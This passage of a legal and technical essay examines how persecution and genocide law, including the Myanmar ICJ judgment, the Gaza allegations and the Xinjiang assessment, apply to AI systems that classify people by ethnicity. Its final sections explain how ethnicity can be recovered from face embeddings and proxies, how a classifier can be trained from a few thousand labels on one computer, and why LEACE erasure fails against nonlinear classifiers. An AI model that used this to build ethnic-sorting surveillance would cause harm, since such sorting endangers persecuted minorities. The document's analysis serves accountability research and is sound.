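The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its assessment of Xinjiang on 31 August 2022, based on interviews with 40 people with first-hand knowledge of the region and on official documents, satellite images and other research. It found serious human rights violations in China's campaign against terrorism and "extremism", including arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. The office concluded that the extent of this detention, in the context of wider restrictions on rights, "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity".

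The word "may" matters because OHCHR is not a court and did not decide whether each element of persecution was present. It did examine how apparently neutral laws had led to discriminatory detention. China's definitions of terrorism and extremism were so vague that officials could treat ordinary religious practice or contact with people abroad as a warning sign.

In its assessment, OHCHR described cameras, phone checks and officials' stays in people's homes, and concluded that the authorities had unduly restricted privacy and freedom of movement in a discriminatory way. It also urged surveillance companies to examine whether their products contributed to such harm. But its discussion of crimes against humanity was based mainly on detention, and did not depend on whether cameras could identify people as Uyghur from their faces.

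In a long reply published with the assessment, China said that the findings rested on disinformation from anti-China forces and that its measures were a lawful response to terrorism that protected the rights of all ethnic groups. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, not to debate the assessment, without ruling on whether the findings were correct.

### The ICJ on the occupied Palestinian territory

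In its advisory opinion of 19 July 2024, the ICJ concluded, by 11 votes to four, that Israel's continued presence in the territories it has occupied since 1967 was unlawful. The court also found that Israel's residence permit policy, restrictions on movement and demolition of Palestinian homes treated Palestinians differently without reasonable and objective grounds or a legitimate public aim. It found that together these policies amounted to systemic discrimination based on, among other things, race, religion or ethnic origin, in breach of ICERD and the human rights covenants.

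The court also found a near-complete separation between settlers and Palestinians in the West Bank and East Jerusalem, and held that this breached Article 3 of ICERD. That article condemns both racial segregation and apartheid, and the court did not specify which it had found. Judge Tladi read the finding as one of apartheid, while Judge Nolte thought the court lacked the evidence to establish the intent that apartheid requires.

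Israel sent a short written statement but took no part in the hearings. It called the questions put to the court biased and argued that they ignored its security and bypassed negotiations with the Palestinians. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejected the opinion, saying that the Jewish people were not occupiers in their own land. El Johari, in *Israel's use of Military AI-systems in the occupied territories of Palestine*, describes Israel's older position that the Fourth Geneva Convention does not formally apply to the territories because they had no legitimate sovereign before Israel took control of them. Israel says it observes the Convention's humanitarian provisions voluntarily. Advisory opinions are not binding, but the treaties and customary rules they interpret are.

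The court's findings on discrimination are relevant to Red Wolf, the face recognition system at checkpoints in Hebron, although none of them depended on surveillance technology. Israel could defend Red Wolf as sorting people by legal status and security risk, but the court looked past legal status to how the policies treated Palestinians as a group. It also held that protecting settlers could not justify treating Palestinians differently, because the settlements themselves are unlawful. This removes an obvious defence of checkpoints that protect settlers in the middle of a Palestinian city. Preventing attacks on soldiers or inside Israel could still be a legitimate aim, but Israel would have to show why that aim requires a database of Palestinian faces that includes people under no suspicion.

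El Johari tests a related system, Blue Wolf, under the right to privacy. Such a system needs a clear legal basis and a legitimate aim, and must be necessary and proportionate. It is hard to justify scanning a whole population merely because the scan finds a few dangerous people. This objection is separate from discrimination, because if the army scanned settlers as well, it would treat the two groups more equally but intrude on more people's privacy.

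### Lawful uses of group data

Some rules require officials to sort people. Additional Protocol I requires a party to hold detained children separately from adults, unless families are housed together. Age-estimation software could help when a teenager has no papers, but it is most likely to misclassify people close to 18. A cautious procedure would also use any available documents and relatives' accounts, and treat the person as a child if doubt remained.

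Whether sorting people protects them depends on its purpose and consequences. At Srebrenica in 1995, Bosnian Serb forces separated women, children and the elderly from the men, and then killed thousands of men and boys. *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature* recounts that their commander, Ratko Mladić, cited the release of the first group as proof that he had respected civilians. A classifier that separated people by age and sex without error could have been used to carry out his orders.

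Group data can also help an army reduce harm. The ICRC recommends recording civilian casualties by sex and age so that planners can foresee who will suffer in later attacks. It cites 2019 figures in which 29% of young women in Afghanistan could read, compared with 80% of young men. A leaflet without pictures would therefore fail to warn most young women. The ICRC recognises that armies could misuse detailed data about civilians, but notes that commanders can often act on general patterns instead. For example, an army can print pictures on its leaflets without knowing which women in a village can read.

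Without group labels, it is harder to audit a system for bias and harder for victims to prove discrimination by effect. Kamunde, a Kenyan lawyer who took part in the discussion of Dvaladze's book, argues that software could help prevent discrimination because people can audit it and it does not get tired. But an auditor has to compare error rates between groups, which is impossible if an army has deleted every record of ethnicity.

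The auditor can detect a disparity without recording everyone's ethnicity. In the example of a million adults, a random sample of 2,000 civilians from each group would contain about 110 wrongly flagged people from group B and 10 from the rest of the population, which is easily enough to reveal the elevenfold gap. An independent body could ask the people in the sample for their ethnicity, keep the answers from the soldiers who use the system, publish only the totals and then destroy the individual records.

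## The law of genocide and group classification

Persecution requires proof that officials selected their victims because of their group. Genocide also requires proof of an intent to destroy the group. The two genocide cases that the ICJ decided before 2026 failed mainly because that intent was not proved, and a classifier's records help least in proving it.

### The elements of the crime

To find genocide under Article II of the Genocide Convention, a court needs proof of four things:

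- The victims belonged to a national, ethnical, racial or religious group. Political movements, social classes and the sexes do not count.
- Someone committed one of five acts against them: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group physically, preventing births, or forcibly transferring its children to another group.
- That person meant to commit the act.
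- That person also meant to destroy the group, in whole or in part, "as such".

Suppose a soldier at the checkpoint deliberately shoots and kills a driver whom the software has labelled "group B". The killing is genocide only if the soldier aimed to destroy group B. His conduct proves an act and the intent to commit it, but it doesn't prove that aim, because he may have wanted the car, taken the driver for a fighter, or hated the group without aiming to destroy it.

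"Destroy" means physical or biological destruction. Banning a language or demolishing mosques does not qualify, though a court may treat it as evidence of the perpetrators' intent. "In part" means a substantial part of the group. "As such" means that the perpetrator targets people because they belong to the group. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for Rwanda held in *Niyitegeka* (2004) that the perpetrator may have other motives too, so a killer who also wants his victim's land can still be guilty. The law professor Martin (2026) points out in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that genocide does not, in principle, require anyone to be killed.

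### How tribunals decide who belongs to a group

The Rwanda tribunal faced this problem in its first judgment, *Akayesu* (1998), which was the first genocide conviction by an international court. Jean-Paul Akayesu was the mayor of Taba, a district where Hutu militias killed Tutsi in 1994. The judges defined an ethnic group as one whose members share a language or culture. But Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, practised the same religions and had much the same culture, so by that definition the Tutsi were not a separate ethnic group.

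The judges relied on how Rwandans and their government classified people. The law required everyone to carry an identity card stating their ethnic group, a practice dating from Belgian rule in the 1930s. Children took their father's group. Witnesses answered without hesitation when the court asked their ethnic group. The judges also reasoned that the Convention's drafters had wanted to protect every stable and permanent group, but later tribunals have not adopted that wider reading.

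The cards were evidence and also a way to select victims. At roadblocks, soldiers and militiamen checked them and killed people whose cards were marked "Tutsi". An identity card that records ethnicity, as Chinese cards also do, makes an ethnicity classifier unnecessary. The killers judged people without cards by their appearance, and killed some Hutu because they resembled the stereotype of a Tutsi.

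Later judgments gave more weight to perception. In *Rutaganda* (1999), the tribunal described membership as essentially subjective, since the perpetrator perceives the victim as belonging to a group he wants to destroy. It added that perception alone is not enough, so a perpetrator cannot create a protected group by inventing a category. The group must also have a positive identity of its own, and the ICJ held in 2007 that "non-Serbs" therefore did not qualify. By the same reasoning, if software sorts faces into "Uyghur" and "non-Uyghur", only the first label names a protected group.

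A state's refusal to recognise a group makes little difference to whether genocide law protects it. Myanmar's authorities have long denied that the Rohingya are one of the country's ethnic groups and often call them Bengalis. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) deals with whether they are a protected group in only three of its 646 paragraphs.

Misclassifying a victim can affect whether the killing counts as genocide. Suppose a militia shoots 1,000 people whom its software has labelled "group B", but 100 of them belong to group A. If the perpetrator's perception determines group membership, all 1,000 killings can be acts of genocide. But the International Criminal Court's Elements of Crimes, which guide its judges, require that the victim "belonged to" the targeted group. On a strict reading, the 100 killings would not be completed acts of genocide, although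 prosecutors could charge them as attempts or as crimes against humanity.

*Akayesu* shows how much a perpetrator's classification of a victim can differ from the victim's own. The judges heard that killers had targeted Hutu women pregnant by Tutsi men because the children would have been Tutsi. Such differences matter most when an individual is tried for particular killings. In a case against a state, the killings of victims who did belong to the targeted group would usually be enough to establish the acts, and mistakes about other victims would not change whom the perpetrators were trying to kill.

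### Inferring intent from conduct

Few leaders write down a plan to destroy a group, so courts usually have to infer intent from what people did. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), the ICJ held that a pattern of conduct proves genocidal intent only if it "could only point to the existence of such intent". Only the events at Srebrenica in July 1995, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, met this test. The court also found mass killings and brutal detention camps elsewhere in Bosnia, but was not convinced that the perpetrators had meant to destroy the group. It did not hold Serbia responsible for committing the genocide at Srebrenica, because the killers were not Serbian state organs and Serbia had not directed them.

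In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), the International Court of Justice restated that genocidal intent must be the only inference a court could reasonably draw from the pattern of conduct. The court found that Serb forces had killed and seriously harmed many Croats, but concluded that the forces had wanted to drive Croats out of the territory. It compared the number of victims with the size of the targeted population to see whether the forces had used their opportunities to destroy that population. It also rejected Serbia's counterclaim about Croatia's 1995 offensive against the Serbs of Krajina.

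Martin warns that public debate mixes up three questions: how sure a court must be of the facts, what it may infer from them, and whether intent means purpose or whether knowledge is enough. The ICJ requires "fully conclusive" evidence of the facts. But a court can be certain that soldiers burned hundreds of villages and still not know whether they wanted to destroy the inhabitants or expel them. The third question arises when, for example, a general does not seek a group's destruction but knows that his orders will bring it about. Tribunals have generally required purpose for the main perpetrators.

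### What persuaded the majority in the Myanmar case

In August 2017, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, attacked police and army posts in Rakhine State. Myanmar's army responded with what it called clearance operations. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, a guide that cites the judgment paragraph by paragraph, the court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died. The court also found that more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh and that the operations wholly or partly destroyed about 392 villages.

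For the Bosnian and Croatian cases, the ICJ could draw on years of criminal trials in which defence lawyers had tested the evidence. For Myanmar, it relied mostly on two UN bodies. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic compares the two approaches in a two-part article on EJIL: Talk!, *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). The second part explains that one body, a fact-finding mission, had applied only a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard. The court therefore treated the mission's findings with some caution, although it considered the methods rigorous. It gave considerable weight to the other body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), which collects evidence to the standard of a criminal trial. The judges also heard a few witnesses in January 2026; the IIMM lists three and an expert for The Gambia, and one for Myanmar.

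The International Court of Justice grouped the evidence of intent under four headings.

| Heading | Evidence |
|---|---|
| General context | Discriminatory laws, hate speech, earlier military operations and forced displacement |
| Selective targeting | The choice of Rohingya villages and victims, and the razing of villages combined with organised resettlement of other communities |
| Acts that violate the group's foundations | Sexual violence and the targeting of children |
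| System and scale | How systematic the conduct was, and how much of it there was |

The second heading comes closest to classification, which the army could do without software. Rohingya and Rakhine Buddhists mostly lived in separate villages, so location was an excellent proxy for group membership. The UN mission reported in 2018 that fire often destroyed a Rohingya village but left a neighbouring Rakhine one intact. Officials had also classified people in written records for decades, and the judgment examines how Myanmar's laws on citizenship, marriage and births affected the Rohingya.

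Selective targeting alone would have been consistent with expulsion or persecution. The other evidence was needed to rule out Myanmar's explanation that its forces were fighting terrorists. According to the guide, the judges accepted that the attacks on the posts had happened, but found many features of the operations "inconsistent with an intent to carry out counter-insurgency operations". Rape and the killing of small children were presumably among them, since neither helps an army find insurgents. The court said it was "fully convinced" that the forces had intended to destroy a substantial part of Myanmar's Rohingya.

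The court rejected some of The Gambia's claims. According to Khaled Elmahmoud's *Displacement, Destruction, and Restitution* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it was not satisfied that the living conditions imposed on the Rohingya were objectively capable of physically destroying a substantial part of the group. The judges also held, by 14 votes to one, that Myanmar had not directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide. They found, by 11 votes to four, that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible. The guide adds that the court ordered Myanmar to make it safe for displaced Rohingya to return and to restore or replace their property. Myanmar must compensate them where this falls short, and must report to the court on its progress within two years.

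Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reports.

### Expulsion or destruction

The six dissenting judges had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but they did not think genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation of the evidence. In their view, forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations.

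Part of the dispute in earlier cases arose because the phrase "the only reasonable inference" is ambiguous. It could mean that genocidal intent must be the only intent the evidence supports, so that any wish to expel people would defeat the claim. The court rejected that reading. In *The Only Reasonable Inference*, Klamberg (2026) notes that the majority and minority agreed on this point, and that other aims, such as displacement, do not in themselves exclude genocide. He proposes that courts ask whether the evidence supports each alternative explanation and whether that explanation excludes an intent to destroy.

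If soldiers burn a village's houses but leave the road to the border open, the aim of expelling the inhabitants explains everything they did. That aim explains less if the soldiers first surround the village, shoot people who run and kill the children, because those people can no longer leave. But it may still explain something, since a massacre in one village can frighten the inhabitants of fifty others into fleeing.

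The casualty figures give the dissent some support. By the court's minimum estimate of deaths, about 70 people reached Bangladesh alive for each person killed. An army that intended to destroy the Rohingya might have tried harder to stop them from escaping. But genocidal intent does not depend on success, and the judgment devotes a separate section to attacks on Rohingya who were fleeing.

The court confirmed that displacement is not in itself one of the five acts of genocide. But as Elmahmoud explains, the judges held that the circumstances of displacement can cause serious mental harm, which is one of those acts. They pointed to separated families, dead relatives, burned homes, the conditions of the flight and years of being unable to return. The dissenters questioned whether the evidence showed harm that severe, and warned against treating the suffering that comes with any displacement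 as an element of genocide.

Displacement could therefore help The Gambia prove both an act and the intent behind it. Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, argue that the court's approach makes it hard to distinguish ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and genocide, and that blurring them will not necessarily strengthen the Convention. "Ethnic cleansing", which usually means making an area ethnically homogeneous by force, is not a separate crime in international law. The ICJ held in 2007 that it is genocide only if it meets all the elements of Article II.

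On the day of the judgment, Milanovic thought it fair to say, in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), that the court had become more flexible about evidence but had not expanded the definition of genocide beyond reasonable interpretation. After studying the opinions, he saw some validity in the dissenters' charge that the majority had kept the old test in form but weakened it in practice, though he considered the majority's approach legitimate on the whole. The dissenters include the judges who had sat in the Bosnian and Croatian cases. Milanovic writes that people can reasonably disagree about whether Croatia would have won under the 2026 approach.

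The criticism is therefore stronger as a point about proof than about definition. A state can no longer fully answer an allegation of genocide, if it ever could, by showing that it wanted to expel the group. It must also show that this aim explains the worst of what its forces did.

### Does compliance with IHL answer a genocide claim?

An army accused of genocide may reply that it attacked only lawful targets and that the civilian deaths were proportionate. Lizaveta Tarasevich's *Awful but Lawful?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) traces how the ICJ has dealt with this argument. In 2015 the court described the Genocide Convention and IHL as "two distinct bodies of rules, pursuing different aims", but added that IHL might be relevant to whether an act is genocide. It also said that an act lawful under IHL could still breach another obligation.

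In the same judgment, the court held that civilian deaths are not "killing" in the Convention's sense if attacks are aimed exclusively at military targets and nobody intends those deaths. Such deaths lack the third element of the crime, the intent to kill.

Milanovic reports that, in its 2026 judgment, the court held that a killing need not violate IHL to count as an act of genocide, although compliance or non-compliance can be relevant to intent. If an army cancels strikes when children appear, that is good evidence that it does not want to destroy the group. Repeatedly killing people it has already captured is strong evidence that its conduct is worse than careless.

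Compliance with the rules on attack cannot be a complete defence to genocide. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an army wants to wipe out a small ethnic group whose men have nearly all joined an armed force. Killing each of these fighters in combat could be lawful under those rules, but the army would still be destroying a substantial part of the group because of who its members are. It is also a mistake to infer genocide from war crimes, because a commander who bombs indiscriminately breaks the law of distinction whether or not he cares which group the victims belong to.

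How the court would apply this to an air war is still uncertain. Milanovic points out that the vast majority of victims in the Myanmar case were already in the army's power, so the judges had little need to decide whether the targeting rules could justify their deaths.

### Can separately approved strikes form one pattern?

A modern air campaign may consist of thousands of strikes, each with its own target, estimate of civilian deaths and approving officer. A claimant can argue that the strikes together show genocidal intent, even if the record of any single strike does not. A defendant can reply that if each strike has a military explanation, the campaign as a whole has one too.

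The law permits the claimant's argument, since inferring intent from a pattern means looking at acts together. It doesn't follow that a large enough number of strikes proves intent. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after = odds before × L_1 × L_2 × … × L_n

The odds compare the explanation that the army wants to destroy the group with the explanation that it has only military aims. Each L is the probability of a particular strike under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. If a strike is equally likely under both, its L is 1, and 5,000 such strikes do not change the odds. If each strike is 1% more likely under the first explanation, 1,000 strikes multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000.

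That second result holds only if each strike is separate evidence, which it usually is not. If one order set the permitted number of civilian deaths for the whole campaign, 1,000 strikes that follow it are largely evidence of one decision. A court would learn more from the order and the reasons for it than from the thousandth strike. Judges do not calculate such odds, and "only reasonable inference" is a stricter test than "very likely". But the formula shows that they should look for features that military aims do not explain.

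Planning software could record such features. Suppose it offers two ways to kill the same man that are equally likely to succeed, one at home with 12 relatives and the other on the road with one passenger. An officer who chooses the house once may have a good reason. If officers choose the house in 900 of 1,000 such cases, the pattern needs an explanation, but that explanation could still be speed, habit or indifference to civilian lives. Indifference may be enough to prove a breach of the duty to take precautions, but it is not an intent to destroy the group.

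The files may also prove knowledge. If planners approve 1,000 strikes with an expected 15 civilian deaths each, they know that about 15,000 civilians will probably die. Courts that require purpose can treat this knowledge as evidence of intent, and its weight depends on what else the state was doing. Strikes carried out while escape routes are open and food is plentiful support a different inference from the same strikes during a siege.

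### What a classifier proves

Suppose investigators recover the checkpoint software's records and find that it labelled 10,000 drivers "group B". As in a persecution case, the records help prove that the army selected people because of their group, which is what "as such" requires.

The label, the model and the error rate do not show what the army wanted to achieve, because they would be the same whether soldiers turned back everyone with the label, detained them or shot them. Only the shootings look like genocide. Even then, a court would need evidence that the soldiers meant to destroy a substantial part of the group and not, for example, to terrorise the rest into leaving. Orders would be better evidence of this than the classifier. An order to kill everyone labelled "group B", whatever their age and suspicion score, would be very hard to explain without an intent to destroy the group.

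Records can also help the defence. If an army released members of an ethnic group who had low suspicion scores and held only those with high ones, it was apparently looking for fighters. That inference is weaker if the score depended on the ethnic label, or if commanders lowered the threshold until most adults in the group exceeded it.

Sorting people by sex or age can be part of a plan to destroy a protected group, even though sex and age do not themselves define one. The forces at Srebrenica let most of the women go, and lawyers for the Bosnian Serb general Radislav Krstić argued that an army that spares women does not intend to destroy a group. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges disagreed. They reasoned that killing the men of a patriarchal community would prevent it from ever re-establishing itself there, and that the killers knew this. Records from an age and sex classifier would therefore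 be evidence of genocide only together with proof of what happened to the men and why.

An algorithm has no intent, so investigators must look for intent in the people who chose the categories, set the threshold and decided what would happen to anyone above it. If a model learns a proxy for ethnicity that nobody programmed, and commanders read that nearly all the dead belong to one group but change nothing, this is evidence that they knew about the pattern, but not necessarily that they intended to destroy the group. A general who orders the destruction of a group has the necessary intent even if software selects the victims.

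### The allegations over Gaza

On 16 September 2025, a UN commission of inquiry on the occupied Palestinian territory concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found Israel responsible for four of the five genocidal acts, all except the forcible transfer of children. It held that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference from statements by Israeli leaders and from a pattern of conduct that included the killing of civilians, the siege, the restriction of food and the destruction of medical care. Israel's foreign ministry rejected the report as "distorted and false", accused the commission's members of serving Hamas and called for the commission's abolition.

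The commission is an investigative body, not a court, and it applied a "reasonable grounds" standard, which is lower than the ICJ's. If the ICJ treats the commission's report as it treated the UN mission's reports on Myanmar, it will use the findings with some caution and examine how the commission reached them. Navi Pillay, who chaired the commission, was one of the three judges in *Akayesu* and an ad hoc judge in the Myanmar case, where she was in the majority.

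South Africa brought its case against Israel in December 2023. In January 2024 the ICJ found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed were plausible, and ordered Israel to take measures to prevent acts of genocide and to allow humanitarian aid. It did not decide whether genocide was taking place. South Africa filed its full written argument in October 2024, and the court later gave Israel more time for its defence. As of late November 2026, the court had not ruled on whether Israel had breached the Genocide Convention.

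Israel's main defence is that it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinians as a group. It says its attacks comply with IHL, that it warns civilians to leave and lets aid in, and that Hamas endangers civilians by operating among them. The Myanmar judgment weakens this defence in one respect. The Straits Times' *Myanmar genocide judgment may bolster Gaza case against Israel* (2026) quotes legal experts who consider the judgment a precedent for the view that genocidal intent can coexist with a military objective. Michael Becker, a former legal officer at the court, said in Anadolu's *Myanmar genocide ruling offers ‘blueprint’ for South Africa’s case against Israel* that such intent had proved "not impossible to establish".

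Other parts of the judgment are less helpful to South Africa. Milanovic notes that hostilities caused most of the deaths in Gaza, so Israel can offer a military explanation that was largely unavailable to Myanmar. The siege is central to the allegations against Israel, but the court rejected the claim about living conditions in Myanmar because it was not satisfied that they could physically destroy a substantial part of the group. South Africa will have to prove that conditions in Gaza could do so. Mann (2026), in *After Myanmar*, expects the ruling to make the legal case against Israel considerably stronger but thinks political considerations may make the judges more cautious. The majority was also narrow, at eight to five without the two ad hoc judges chosen by the parties, and the court's membership is changing.

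The reported targeting systems would be only part of the evidence of intent, and that part is mixed. Lavender rated people for membership of armed groups. An army that wanted to kill Palestinians simply as Palestinians would not have needed such ratings, so they support Israel's account of whom it was trying to hit. They do not explain why commanders reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior suspect, or why the rating threshold dropped when targets ran short. Those reports suggest that the army gave civilian lives very little weight. A court would need other evidence to find an intent to destroy the group, such as leaders' statements or the restriction of food.

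An officer in *NAZA* said that the objective was "to destroy". If the officer meant Hamas, the statement describes a war aim. If the officer meant Gaza's population, the statement is direct evidence of what one officer believed, and a court would ask how that officer knew what the government intended. Israel's lawyers could not question the officer, because the source is anonymous.

### The duty to prevent genocide

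States must refrain from committing genocide and must also prevent it, including genocide by people outside their own forces. The ICJ held in 2007 that the duty to prevent requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people who may commit genocide, which in turn depends on its distance from the events and its political, military and other links to those people. A state cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

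The duty to prevent genocide begins when a state learns of a serious risk of genocide, or "should normally have learned" of it. Serbia breached this duty. It supplied and paid the Bosnian Serb army, and it knew of the deep hatred between the Bosnian Serbs and the Muslims of the Srebrenica region. The court held that Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk once Srebrenica fell, though it did not find that Serbia knew a massacre was coming. Serbia owed no compensation, because nobody could show with enough certainty that its intervention would have averted the killings.

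Under the 2007 judgment, a state could breach this duty only if genocide took place. In the Myanmar judgment, the court recognised that a state may breach it when there is a serious risk of genocide, as Pavlopoulos (2026) explains in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*. Milanovic calls this the one clear departure from the court's earlier case law. The new rule fits the purpose of prevention better, because under the old one a state that ignored every warning breached the duty only if the killers went ahead.

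In Myanmar's case, the breach concerned civilians who had joined its forces in the attacks. The court held, by nine votes to six, that the authorities had done nothing to restrain them.

The change could matter more for other states. One government might supply another with software that labels faces by ethnicity, along with engineers to maintain it. The label alone does not indicate a serious risk of genocide, because states also use such labels for surveillance and discrimination. That would change if UN reports described massacres of the labelled group, officials called its members vermin, and the engineers could see that soldiers were using the alerts to choose villages. The supplying government should then know of the risk, even if no minister has read the reports. It also has influence, since it can withdraw the engineers and stop the updates. A government that sold such a system years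 ago and has no further contact with the buyer has much less influence, so the duty would require less of it.

Courts have so far been slow to order suppliers to stop. In April 2024 the ICJ declined Nicaragua's request for emergency measures against German arms exports to Israel, partly because Germany had by then licensed few weapons of war. But it refused to dismiss the case and reminded all states of their obligations when transferring arms to parties to a conflict.

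## Whether demographic classifiers can be technically restricted

A supplier could try to make software that cannot sort people by group, rather than wait for reports of massacres before acting. The simplest attempt is to delete the ethnic label from the output.

### Deleting the label

With one update, the supplier could remove the layer of the checkpoint system that returned "ethnic group B" and leave face recognition in place. The soldier would no longer see a label, but face recognition would still need its embeddings, which contain most of the information the deleted layer used.

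*TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) measured how well sex and ethnicity can be predicted from the embeddings of ArcFace, a common face recognition method. The recognition network had not been trained to predict either trait. The best new classifiers trained on its embeddings reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy in each group) of 96.0% for sex and 90.0% for four ethnic groups, when tested on people who were not in the training data. Guessing would score 50% and 25%.

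Networks can also detect differences that people cannot see. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of a study published in 2022, reports that standard models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other medical images. Clinical experts cannot tell race from these images, but the models could do so even after the researchers cropped them or added noise. Nobody can blur out this information without knowing which part of the image carries it.

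The same problem arises with behavioural data and text. *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (2026) describes how embeddings in log-in systems that recognise users by their behaviour can leak sex, age and height. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple classifiers trained on embeddings of Reddit comments could often infer the writer's gender or country of origin better than a naive guess.

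### Why proxies can replace the label

Deleting the label changes even less when the system also has a person's name, district and dialect. In an invented country, 20% of people belong to group B. One man's surname is five times as common in group B as among other people. Members of B are also four times as likely to live in his district and six times as likely to speak his dialect. If these clues are independent within each group, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

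odds that he belongs to B = (0.20 / 0.80) × 5 × 4 × 6 = 30

Odds of 30 to 1 are a probability of about 97%, so recording his ethnicity would add very little. Deleting his district as well would leave odds of 7.5 to 1, or 88%. The true probability would usually be lower because real clues overlap, since people from one district often share a dialect. But a model can learn from its training data to rely on such clues without calculating the probability, as in Wolf's example.

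Ordinary writing contains similar clues. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a short post that names neither its writer nor a city, but mentions traffic near the "Industrial Area roundabout", the price of karak (a spiced tea) and watching the 2010 Asian Games after school. A language model could use these details to place the writer in Doha and estimate their age at 28 to 33. According to *Beyond PII* (2025), tools that remove names and places are not very effective against such implicit clues. *Position* (2025) warns that language models can infer ethnicity from ordinary conversation, but found that only 5.8% of the privacy research it surveyed dealt with such indirect inference.

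Even a system's intended output can reveal a person's group, which He, Li and colleagues (2026) call imputation in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. In the earlier example of a million adults, group B made up 10% of the population but 6,345 of the 18,900 people the system flagged. Someone who knows only that the system flagged a man can therefore raise their estimate of the probability that he belongs to B from 10% to 34%. The supplier could prevent this only by changing whom the system flags.

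### Withholding labelled data

Training a new classifier requires labelled examples, so another option is to restrict access to such data. It is too late to do this for broad racial categories, because FairFace, which *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) describes as 108,501 images labelled with seven race groups, is already public.

People can also make new labels with existing software. *D3G* (2025) describes using the FairFace classifier to label a different collection of photographs. General vision-language models can label photographs too. The diffusion models that Atabuzzaman and Thomas tested gave a valid race label for all 1,988 photographs in every run, although many of the labels were wrong. A classifier trained on machine-made labels will tend to copy such mistakes.

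Withholding data protects a group more when public datasets leave that group out. FairFace has no category for Uyghurs or Rohingya, so a company or militia that wanted to recognise them would have to collect and label faces itself. Governments often have such data already. China's identity cards, for instance, carry both a photograph and the holder's ethnicity.

Published work suggests that a new classifier needs few labels. In his later paper, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Dasanaike used a large language model to label about 1,200 American voters by race, then trained a very small model on those labels. The small model's accuracy rose from 7.3% to 75.7%, compared with 83.3% for the large model. In his earlier test on Lebanese religious sects, small models trained on 800 labels reached only 52% to 65% accuracy. The face classifiers in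 *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* used ten photographs of each person and embeddings from existing models.

Training a demographic classifier on face embeddings takes very little computing power. A layer that sorts embeddings of 512 numbers into four groups has 512 × 4 = 2,048 weights, plus four constants. One pass through 10,000 labelled faces takes about 20 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in less than a second. Turning the photographs into embeddings takes longer, but an ordinary computer can do that too.

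A crude classifier therefore probably requires between one thousand and a few thousand labels and a single computer, assuming that the groups differ in ways that appear in the data. Most of the remaining work is finding people whose group is known, which helps to explain Healy's estimate of thousands of hours for a Uyghur face classifier.

### Removing group information from embeddings

Concept erasure uses a formula to remove what embeddings reveal about one attribute, such as ethnicity, while altering everything else as little as possible. A well-known method, LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), comes with a mathematical guarantee. *LEACE* (2023) proves that if every group has the same average embedding, a linear classifier can do no better at predicting the attribute than to give everybody the same scores, which in practice means always guessing the most common group.

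A linear classifier calculates a weighted sum, s = w·x + b, where x is the embedding, w is the set of weights and b is a constant. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the sum is linear, a group's average score is the score of its average embedding. Groups with the same average embedding therefore have the same average score.
2. Training minimises a penalty for wrong scores. The usual penalties are convex, which means that the average penalty for several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average.
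3. Giving everybody the common average score therefore never increases the total penalty, so no linear classifier can do better than one that ignores the embeddings.

The converse is also true. If the groups' averages differ, some linear classifier will do better than guessing, at least by the penalty that engineers most often use. LEACE makes the averages equal with this formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

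Here μ is the average of all the embeddings. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The formula subtracts this part from the embedding. With two groups, it removes only one direction out of perhaps 512.

The other directions can still distinguish the groups. In this example, four people have embeddings of two numbers each.

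| Person | First number | Second number | Group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | A | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | B | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | B | −1 |

Both groups have an average of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. A linear classifier trained in the usual way would give everybody a 50% chance of belonging to A. But multiplying the two numbers, a nonlinear operation, separates the groups perfectly, and even a small neural network can learn a rule that works the same way.

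The guarantee applies to the penalty, not the number of correct answers. A line that separates person 1 from the other three would classify three of the four people correctly, but ordinary training rejects it because person 2 is far on the wrong side. If the score is the sum of the two numbers minus one, the average penalty under the standard logistic formula is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for giving everybody 50%.

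Results on real faces are similar to those in the example. Öztürk and colleagues found that LEACE reduced a linear classifier's balanced accuracy for sex from 65.1% to 48.0%, no better than guessing. A nonlinear classifier scored 95.8% before LEACE and 96.0% after.

Equal averages for whole groups can also conceal differences among the people a system has flagged. Imagine a system that reduces each person to one number. It flags 20% of group A and 80% of group B, and these are the average numbers:

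| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 0 | −3 |
| Flagged | 5 | 2 |
| Whole group | 1 | 1 |

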